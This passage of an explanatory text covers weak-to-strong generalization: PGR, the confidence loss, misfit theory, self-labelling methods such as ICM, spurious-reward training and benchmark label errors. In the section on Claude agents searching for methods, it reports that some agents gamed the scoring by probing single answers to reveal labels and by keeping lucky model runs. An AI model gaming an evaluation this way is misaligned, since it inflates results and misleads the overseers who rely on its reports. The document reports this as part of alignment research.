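| Weaker student | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 = 0.58 |

The stronger student gained more accuracy but has the lower PGR, because its possible gain was much larger. A small improvement can therefore have a high PGR.

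Random errors in the test labels don't affect the PGR on yes/no questions, as long as they are independent of the models' errors. An error rate of η multiplies every difference between two scores by 1−2η, and this factor cancels because the PGR is a ratio of two such differences. A bias in the supposedly correct labels changes the PGR, because the model trained on those labels learns the bias and scores higher as a result.

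### Language questions, chess puzzles and preferences

The main experiments covered three kinds of task. The first used 22 sets of questions about language, science, ethics and common sense, all converted to yes/no form. In the second, the models had to find the best first move in chess puzzles. In the third, they had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using data OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

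| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | Most successful change to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Above 0.2 even for the widest gaps in size, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | Training through models of intermediate size: clear gains, especially for larger students |
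| Preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies, ignoring the preferences: 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

On the chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles after fine-tuning than before. The researchers got better results by having the small model train a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for an even larger one. Training in these steps made little difference on the yes/no questions and none on the preferences.

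The poor result on preferences matters most in practice, because developers rely on reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that without new methods, RLHF would probably work badly for models much more capable than the people labelling their replies. They couldn't explain why preferences were so much harder than the yes/no questions.

The students often improved early in training and then became less accurate as they learned their supervisors' mistakes. Held-out weak labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so they are a worse guide to when to stop training than held-out labels with random errors. On the yes/no questions, stopping when true accuracy was highest, which requires correct labels, would have raised the PGR by about 0.1 compared with stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest.

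### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it disagrees with its supervisor, even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues reduced this pressure with a confidence loss, which also rewards the student for holding to its own opinion:

loss = (1−α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", and f_w is the supervisor's. f̂ is the student's prediction turned into a firm answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. CE is cross-entropy, which measures how badly a prediction fits a target. The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts.

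The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single blended label, (1−α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, the student predicts "no", and α is 0.75. The blended label is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so training now pushes the student towards "no". If the student predicted "yes", the label would be 0.925.

The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student at first learned mainly from its supervisor. They set the cut-off for a firm "yes" so that exactly half the examples in each batch were above it. This cut-off suited their data, in which "yes" and "no" were equally common, but the method requires knowing roughly how common each answer is and works only when there are few possible answers.

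The confidence loss helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor. It made students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases a student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. When the two models were close in size, the loss helped little or did slight harm. There is no good reason to train a student on its own answers when it is hardly more capable than its supervisor, and with α at 1 it would learn only from those answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) therefore stresses checking whether the student can already answer a question correctly before deciding how to improve its supervision.

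### Mistakes that the student can't reproduce

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, even with ordinary fine-tuning. To test whether this could explain the gains, Burns and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on science questions, varying the mistakes in the labels while keeping their accuracy the same. They first gave the supervisor only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce every mistake, and it gained very little. When they replaced those mistakes with an equal number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

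The researchers then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student roughly recovered the supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as Goldberg's linear models did with the psychologists' ratings. In another test, they put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and students learned this mistake much faster than they learned a small model's mistakes.

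### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise version of this idea for predictions that are numbers. Measure every error as an average squared difference, and call the difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the misfit. Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose two flats are identical and each is worth 5 units. The supervisor values them at 4 and 8. The student can't tell the flats apart, so it must give both the same value, and 6 fits the supervisor's two labels best.

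| | First flat | Second flat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Misfit between student and supervisor | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Student's squared error | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The student's error equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student avoids the error that came from valuing identical flats differently, but still overvalues them by 1 on average. If the supervisor had valued both at 6, the student would have copied it exactly, so the misfit would have been zero and the student would have been no more accurate than the supervisor.

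The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The correct answers are among the sets of predictions that the student could learn to make.
- Those sets of predictions are convex, so an average of any two of them is also something the student could learn. This holds if training changes only a network's last, linear layer.
- The student finds the best possible fit to the weak labels, as if it had unlimited data.

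We can then picture each set of predictions as a point. The student's point is the closest one to the supervisor's that the student can reach, and the truth is another point it can reach. The lines from the student's point to the other two meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, and rearranging gives the inequality.

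The first assumption matters most. If one flat is worth 4 and the other 8, and the supervisor is right about both, a student that can't tell them apart still answers 6. The misfit is again 4, but this time the student's mistakes cause all of it. Charikar and colleagues prove a looser version of the result that allows for limited data and a student that can only come close to the truth. The misfit is useful because a developer can measure it without correct labels, but it predicts an improvement only if the student can represent the right answer.

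Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to choosing between categories. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed the first two assumptions by averaging over the chance events in training. In this analysis, the student is sure to gain if its predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced it, because averaging cancels each supervisor's accidental mistakes. This average usually can't be calculated, so the condition is hard to check. The analysis also favours students that make more confident predictions, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

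*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training is meant to reduce that disagreement, but if the two agreed completely, the student would be no better than its supervisor in accuracy or calibration, so it would inherit the supervisor's overconfidence.

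### Learning from similar examples

The misfit inequality doesn't explain where a student's better answers come from. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an explanation based on similar examples. It uses a very crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

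A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by ignoring every other word, and it learns nothing more. If the student instead represents the meaning of sentences, it treats a review and its paraphrases alike. When the rule mislabels a review but gets most of its paraphrases right, this student can't reproduce the mistake without also getting many of the paraphrases wrong, so it fits the labels better by correcting the mistake. Lang and colleagues call this pseudo-label correction. The same student can classify reviews that contain neither word, because they resemble reviews that the rule did label. The researchers call this coverage expansion.

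They trained a linear classifier on top of a network that represents the meaning of sentences, and report the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews | Rule's errors where it gave a label | Student's errors on the same reviews | Student's errors where the rule gave no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of its supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The researchers' theory predicted both results, because they had estimated that mislabelled reviews were much more weakly connected to correctly labelled ones among the positive reviews. An overall accuracy figure can therefore hide a group of examples on which the student is no better than its supervisor.

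A student can also learn clues that its supervisor can't use. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, give the example of a dog, which is easier to recognise by its face than by its tail. A simple supervisor might recognise faces but have to guess when only the tail is visible. It would still correctly label pictures that show both, and a stronger student could learn from these that the tail also indicates a dog. The paper proves that this can happen in an idealised version of image recognition, provided that enough examples contain both clues.

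The student can end up more accurate than its supervisor even if it starts out less accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes how a student that is right 60% of the time might learn from a specially trained supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%, because each has knowledge the other lacks. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar case on a test of graduate-level science, where training only on mathematics raised the student's score from 38.9% to 56.5%. Its small supervisor scored 51.8%.

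### When the advantage disappears

Those accounts assume that the student's examples resemble the ones its supervisor learned from. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied cases where the two differ in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* For example, cows in pictures usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor may partly judge the animal by its background. The unusual pictures, such as cows in deserts, form a minority group.

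Liu and colleagues prove for a simple kind of model that, with enough weak labels, the student outperforms its supervisor if the minority's share of the training data is the same for both. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it may disappear even with unlimited weak labels. So a developer who gives the student a better-balanced set of pictures than the supervisor had may reduce the advantage. Liu and colleagues partly solved the problem by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, which improved results consistently across ten pairs of models.

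More weak labels can make a student less accurate, even when the examples are alike. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a linear student with the same inputs, capacity and training rule as its supervisor. The student can be more accurate than the supervisor, but only with an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few, it misses the real pattern. With more, but still fewer than the number of weights it has to learn, it can't copy the supervisor completely and may keep more of the real pattern than of the noise. With too many, it copies the noise as well.

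When the digit labels had random errors, adding more labels always helped because the errors were unrelated to each other. A fixed supervisor repeats the same mistakes, so a student given more of its labels only learns those mistakes more fully. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which language models, too, eventually lost their advantage as the number of weak labels grew. Longer training can have the same effect. In simulations by Oh and colleagues, a student with plenty of data corrected its supervisor's labels early in training, but fell back almost to the supervisor's accuracy once it had fitted all the labels.

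Developers could instead try to discard the bad labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right but not when 70% to 80% were. Filtering by confidence also can't remove the supervisor's confident mistakes, and *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that these can ruin a student's training when the new examples are unlike the supervisor's own.

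The method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a student with several supervisors. It starts with examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, although it's impossible to tell from unlabelled examples which supervisor to trust without further assumptions. As with the Dawid–Skene method, supervisors that make the same mistake can look more reliable than one that is right.

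### Methods found by Claude agents

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported using AI agents to search for better methods. The supervisor was a language model with half a billion weights, and the student was a newer one with four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

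They then gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy started from a different vague suggestion, ran its own experiments, and shared its results and code with the others. After five days and a total of 800 hours of work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000. This PGR means the student predicted people's preferences almost as well as if it had trained on human labels. It doesn't mean the student was more accurate than those labels, which can contain their own biases.

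The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search and the figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Some agents exploited the scoring system by changing the answer to a single question and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score best. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that involved cheating.

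Tests on other tasks provide better evidence. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematical answers and 0.47 at checking computer code, after the researchers adjusted its settings. The second method they tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied heavily on what the student had already learned, which was much less for code than for mathematics.

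### Correcting labels with the student's prior opinion

Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods in detail. One, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on the half of the weak labels that best fit its own picture of the data, for instance because similar examples have the same label. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the supervisor is wrong and corrects its labels accordingly:

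1. Before any training, ask the student which of two replies is better. Repeat the question in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and turn the answers into a probability. This is the student's prior opinion.
2. Record how confident the supervisor was, how strongly the student preferred one reply, how much its answers varied between wordings, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Use these facts to estimate the supervisor's error rate on each kind of pair, choosing the rates that make the actual weak labels as probable as possible.
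4. Combine the prior opinion with the weak label, giving the label less weight where the supervisor seems unreliable.
5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities. Then use its new predictions to estimate the error rates again, recalculate the labels and retrain, for two rounds in all.

Suppose the student initially thinks that reply A has an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right with probability r on pairs like this, the chance that A is better becomes

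0.8 × (1−r) / (0.8 × (1−r) + 0.2 × r)

| Supervisor's estimated accuracy on such pairs (r) | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 31% |

The method overrides the label from a supervisor that is right 60% of the time and keeps the label from one that is right 90% of the time. It resembles the Dawid–Skene method and that of Raykar and colleagues, except that the error rates vary with the example and the student's predictions take the place of other annotators. As a result, the method will wrongly count a bias that both models share as evidence that the supervisor is reliable.

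Wen and colleagues also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people found helpful. The result improved by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. (Anthropic's summary says that this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the researchers' technical account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78.)

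The researchers attribute this to the untrained model's very weak preferences between the replies. Under the formula, if the student gives A a 52% chance and a supervisor that is right 60% of the time chooses B, the chance that A is better falls to 42%. The method would therefore keep the weak label in nearly every case where the student's preference is this weak, and so correct almost nothing.

Sonnet 4's answers may not have reflected everything it had learned. Wen and colleagues asked it only for a single letter, A or B, and suggest that letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences. They also found that the agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them, which larger models and other data may not share.

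### Whether a small model's mistakes resemble a person's

All these experiments use a small model in place of people, so the results apply to human labels only if students respond to human mistakes in the same way as to a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that human mistakes may be easier for a language model to copy. It was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including people's errors, but had no comparable training in predicting a smaller model's errors. The Maia chess networks' success at predicting human blunders shows that people's mistakes can be predictable.

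To test the effect of making copying easy, the researchers added the weak label to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student only had to repeat its supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, because questions don't normally include the labeller's answer, but a model that could predict that answer might behave similarly.

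The students in the language experiments may also have had an advantage that won't exist for questions too hard for people, because nobody will have written down the answers. They had probably been trained on correct human answers to similar questions, so the weak labels only had to bring out what they had already learned. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this objection, because its students had not been trained on any image labels beforehand and still recovered 0.42 and 0.58 of the gap.

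Human labels might be easier to learn from than a small model's in one respect, because some human mistakes are random. A small model always gives the same prediction for the same example, so none of its mistakes are random in this way.

People also tend to be right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this by training models only on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved overall, including on many puzzles harder than those they had trained on. But on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. Correct labels for easy examples may therefore not be enough to teach a model to solve problems that people can't.

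The researchers suggest a more direct check in which eight- or nine-year-old children label examples for a strong model. Adults could supply the correct answers, and researchers could then calculate the PGR and compare it with the result for a small model that makes as many mistakes as the children.

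## Language models trained on labels they gave themselves

When neither people nor a smaller model can supply good labels, a model can label the examples itself and train on those labels. Engineers used this idea in the 1960s, when Robert Lucky and others at Bell Labs designed receivers for data sent over telephone lines, which distort the signal. These receivers, called decision-directed, first adjusted themselves using a test message stored in advance. Once they were decoding real messages with few errors, they treated their own decisions as correct and kept adjusting as the line changed.

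Pseudo-labelling, which Dong-Hyun Lee described for neural networks in 2013, is similar. A network learns from a few labelled examples, predicts labels for many unlabelled ones, and then trains on those predictions as if they were correct.

Both methods need a low initial error rate, because above a certain rate the mistakes reinforce themselves. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability *p*. It answers three times, and training raises or lowers its accuracy to that of the majority vote. All three answers are right with probability *p*³ and exactly two with probability 3*p*²(1−*p*), so the new accuracy is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

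| Accuracy on the question at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% |

Here, accuracy rises on questions the model initially gets right more than 50% of the time and falls on those it gets right less often than that. If 70% of the questions start at 60% accuracy and the rest at 40%, average accuracy rises from 54% to 66% over the four rounds, although the model ends up nearly always wrong on the second group.

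Language models trained on their own majority votes behave similarly, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. In one study, this training raised a model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. In another, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 training steps, while the rewards kept rising. A third study pooled results from three models and found that they could no longer solve 21.6% of problems and had learned to solve only 0.7%, even though their average accuracy had held steady or risen.

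The method can work at first even when most of the labels, which are the model's majority answers, are wrong. In one case only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When a label was wrong, most of the model's other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly got no reward. As training makes the answers more alike, a wrong answer becomes more likely to match a wrong label and be rewarded.

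Retraining on predicted labels worked in the image experiments because the original errors were random, and the rules of Go corrected the self-taught Go programs. A language model that labels its own examples has neither safeguard. Outside checks help, as in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, where the proof checker Lean tested the majority answers. The resulting model scored 35.4% across nine tests, compared with 35.6% for a model trained on correct answers.

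### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues used no outside labels. They started with pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text. Such a model may already have a concept of correct arithmetic or of a helpful reply but not apply it when answering a question. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together well, in the hope that they do so because they follow that concept.

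ICM scores a set of labels in two ways. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The program hides one label, shows the model the remaining labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. Logical consistency is a check for contradictions. For instance, two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and if reply A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. The overall score is

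U = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the examples are four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test, and the reverse. Labels that favour honesty and correct code follow one idea, so the model might give each label a probability of 90% after seeing the other three. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.4. Labels that favour honesty and cheating follow no obvious idea, so the model might give each one only 50%, for a total of −2.8. Calling all four claims true would also make every label easy to predict, but the claims in each pair contradict each other.

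With 2,000 yes/no examples there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM therefore builds a set gradually:

1. Label a few examples, typically eight, at random.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label. Show the model the other labelled examples and take the label it considers most probable.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try each consistent way of labelling the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
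4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Reduce T a little and repeat from step 2.

The number T works like the temperature in simulated annealing, a standard search technique. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 10, its starting value, but less than a 1% chance when T is 1. Early on, the search can therefore move away from a poor set of labels by accepting a temporarily lower score. The search visited each example two to four times on average. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had found.

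The random starting labels do surprisingly little harm, because the search can go back and change them. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong on one task, accuracy fell only moderately. However, the search often got stuck when every example was labelled at random from the start.

### Comparison with correct labels and human labels

The main tests used Meta's Llama 3 models. In the first, the models checked solutions to school mathematics problems. The second used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer by repeating common misconceptions. In the third, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless.

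| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on correct labels | Trained on crowd workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% | |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | |
| Comparing replies | 68.0% | | 65.5% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | |

Before this training, the same models scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks, where guessing gives about 50%. The results looked so good that the researchers suspected the correct labels had leaked into the experiment. They repeated it on a copy of the data without those labels, and a colleague reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

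The model's advantage over crowd workers is small, and the comparison favors the model. One worker labeled each training pair, while the test labels were majority votes of four people, so the training labels were noisier.

The gap between models and people is larger on the gender task. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, five human annotators identified the man's post only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues chose the task because pretrained models are far better at it than people, and did not aim to improve performance on it. A model trained on its own labels came within a percentage point of the accuracy of one trained on the genders the bloggers stated. Human labels would have been poor training data, since the annotators were right on only 54% of the training examples.

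The researchers also tested whether the models simply tolerate wrong labels, by adding random errors to correct labels until their accuracy exactly matched that of ICM's labels. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. In most of the cases so far, random errors did less harm than systematic ones, but here the models saw only a limited number of labeled examples in a prompt, so random errors had less chance to cancel out. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels also fit the model's existing understanding of the task better, which would include its misunderstandings.

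### A chatbot trained without human preference labels

Wen and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, then tried the method on the company's Claude Sonnet 4. The pretrained model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot with a reward model trained on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products.

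The two chatbots had about the same average score, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the human labels were particularly good for mathematics and coding, where answers are clearly right or wrong. A reward model based on the larger Claude Opus 4 gave all the scores, so the result doesn't show which chatbot people would prefer.

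In separate tests of the two reward models, each trained on 5,000 labels, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two difficult test sets it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other models were close to guessing. But 5,000 self-generated labels were better than 512 human labels by about 6%. Self-labelling is therefore most useful where good human labels are scarce.

### Coherence as a form of regularisation

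It is hard to see how a model can become more accurate without any new information about the right answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain it as regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that a model doesn't fit accidents in its data. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

coherence = Σ log₂ P(answer *n* | answers 1 to *n*−1)

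with the pretrained model supplying the probabilities. Without its minus sign, this is the number of bits needed to write the answers down using a code based on the model's expectations. Answers that follow a familiar pattern take fewer bits.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the best guess for each question. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody has mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise they have mustard or another sauce on burgers, and ketchup or another sauce on fries, with a 17.5% chance of each of the four combinations. For burgers alone, mustard is a better guess than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, and it takes 1.7 bits to describe, compared with 2.5 for any other pair.

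Qiu and colleagues prove that simpler sets of answers come with a stronger guarantee. Suppose we know the right answers to N randomly chosen questions, and a set of answers takes B bits to describe. With probability 1−δ, its accuracy on those N questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

√[(2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 known answers and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 15 percentage points for a set that takes 20 bits to describe and 45 points for one that takes 200. The guarantee is strongest when the code gives correct answers short descriptions, so the code should come from the best available model of how correct answers arise. Qiu and colleagues argue that, for language tasks, this is the pretrained model.

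The theorem guarantees nothing when N is zero, as it is for ICM. The researchers think the supervision has already happened, because the model learned from an enormous amount of human text. They only conjecture that maximising coherence alone can give nearly the same result as combining it with known answers. ICM also differs slightly from the method they analyse, because it predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones. The theorem concerns a worst-case guarantee, and the researchers didn't test whether other kinds of regularisation work better in practice.

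Their own experiment suggests that accuracy can fall if a model keeps revising its answers to make them more coherent. A small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. But accuracy in the best round of each run, typically around the twentieth, averaged 45.9%. That figure is partly luck, because it uses the highest of many varying scores, and identifying the best round requires knowing the correct answers. On questions outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

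### When coherent labels follow the wrong feature

Labels can be perfectly consistent with each other and still not measure what the developer wanted. To show an obvious failure, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to label which of two poems was better. The labels matched that person's preferences no better than guessing. The model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so the method couldn't find the preference without being shown it.

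A more worrying failure occurs when the model has the right concept but another one stands out more. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on political statements that varied independently in truth and in whether they leaned left or right. Most of the methods sorted the statements well by political leaning and badly by truth, whichever the prompt requested. Methods for labelling online comments also found toxicity more easily than the other qualities the researchers asked for.

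They also altered solutions to mathematics problems, for instance by adding exclamation marks or saying that a character agreed with a solution. The changes were unrelated to whether the solution was right, but the most noticeable ones made the methods less accurate. A set of labels that marks every solution with exclamation marks as correct is easy to predict and may contain no contradictions, so neither part of ICM's score would rule it out.

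Canavan and colleagues tested a relative of ICM that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. They also tested methods that look for a sign of truth in the model's internal activity, but they didn't test ICM itself. Two other conditions caused trouble: training data in which nearly all the examples had the same correct label, as when almost every computer command is safe, and a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, where a good method should be confident only about the mathematics. Adding correct labels for easier questions helped only sometimes.

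Qiu and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that pretraining makes most false but coherent sets of answers improbable, since they conflict with so much of what the model has read. That is a reasonable defence against labels that follow a conspiracy theory. It doesn't rule out labels that follow political leaning, which is a real feature of the statements that the model has learned accurately, so someone still has to check which feature the labels follow.

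### Training with random and wrong rewards

If pretrained models already know much of what developers want from them, training labels may mostly draw that knowledge out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an extreme example in *Spurious Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards the attempts whose final answers match an answer key, and training makes those attempts more likely. They then replaced the answer key with worse and worse substitutes. Their model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, before this training.

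| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had won the model's own vote | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues noticed that it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right 61% of the time, much more often than the rest. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its solutions. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of Llama models, and random rewards didn't help them either.

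Random rewards should push the model equally in all directions. Shao and colleagues traced the imbalance to clipping, which limits how far training can change the probability of each word (or part of a word) in one update. Once a probability passes the limit, further pushes in that direction have no effect, but pushes back still do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A word with a probability of 50% can move between 40% and 60%, so clipping affects rises and falls about equally. A word at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping limits only its falls and its probability rises on average. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

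Wu and colleagues think the model already tended to recite answers from memory. They showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases. A Llama model did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero, so the Qwen model had almost certainly seen MATH-500 during pretraining. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

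Researchers still disagree about what causes these gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that such rewards can help even when no test questions have leaked. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that the clipping effect is too weak to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. In a revised summary of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

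Models do seem to learn something extra from correct labels. In Shao's experiments, correct rewards also made the model use more code at first, but it later used less as it became better at solving problems in words. On a competition held after the models' training data ended, models trained with correct rewards did clearly better than those trained with any of the other rewards.

These findings cast doubt on many reports of models that improved by labelling their own answers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One doubtful result is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% through majority voting, because the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could partly recite the competition problems used to measure it. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also train a copy of the model with random rewards, because any improvement in that copy can't have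 come from the labels.

ICM is less open to this objection. Its main results came from Llama models, which random rewards don't improve. Labels with the same number of random errors also worked less well than ICM's. Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's training text contained the test questions, but they say Claude's training text didn't include the examples used for the Claude chatbot.

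## Expert answer keys that models showed to be wrong

Wen and colleagues graded their self-trained models against answer keys that they treated as correct. But people write answer keys too, and mistakes in a key limit even a perfect model's score (the measurement ceiling). As models have improved, their disagreements with a key have become a practical way to find those mistakes.

### Wrong labels in ten standard test sets

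In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten test sets commonly used to compare models. Some of the sets were far too large to check by hand, so the researchers used a model's predictions to flag the labels most likely to be wrong. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example and chose the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the original label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

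| Test set | Flagged labels checked | Confirmed as wrong | Estimated share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.1% |

For QuickDraw, the workers checked only a sample of the 6.8 million flagged sketches. Across the ten sets, they confirmed that an average of 51% of the model-flagged labels they checked were wrong.

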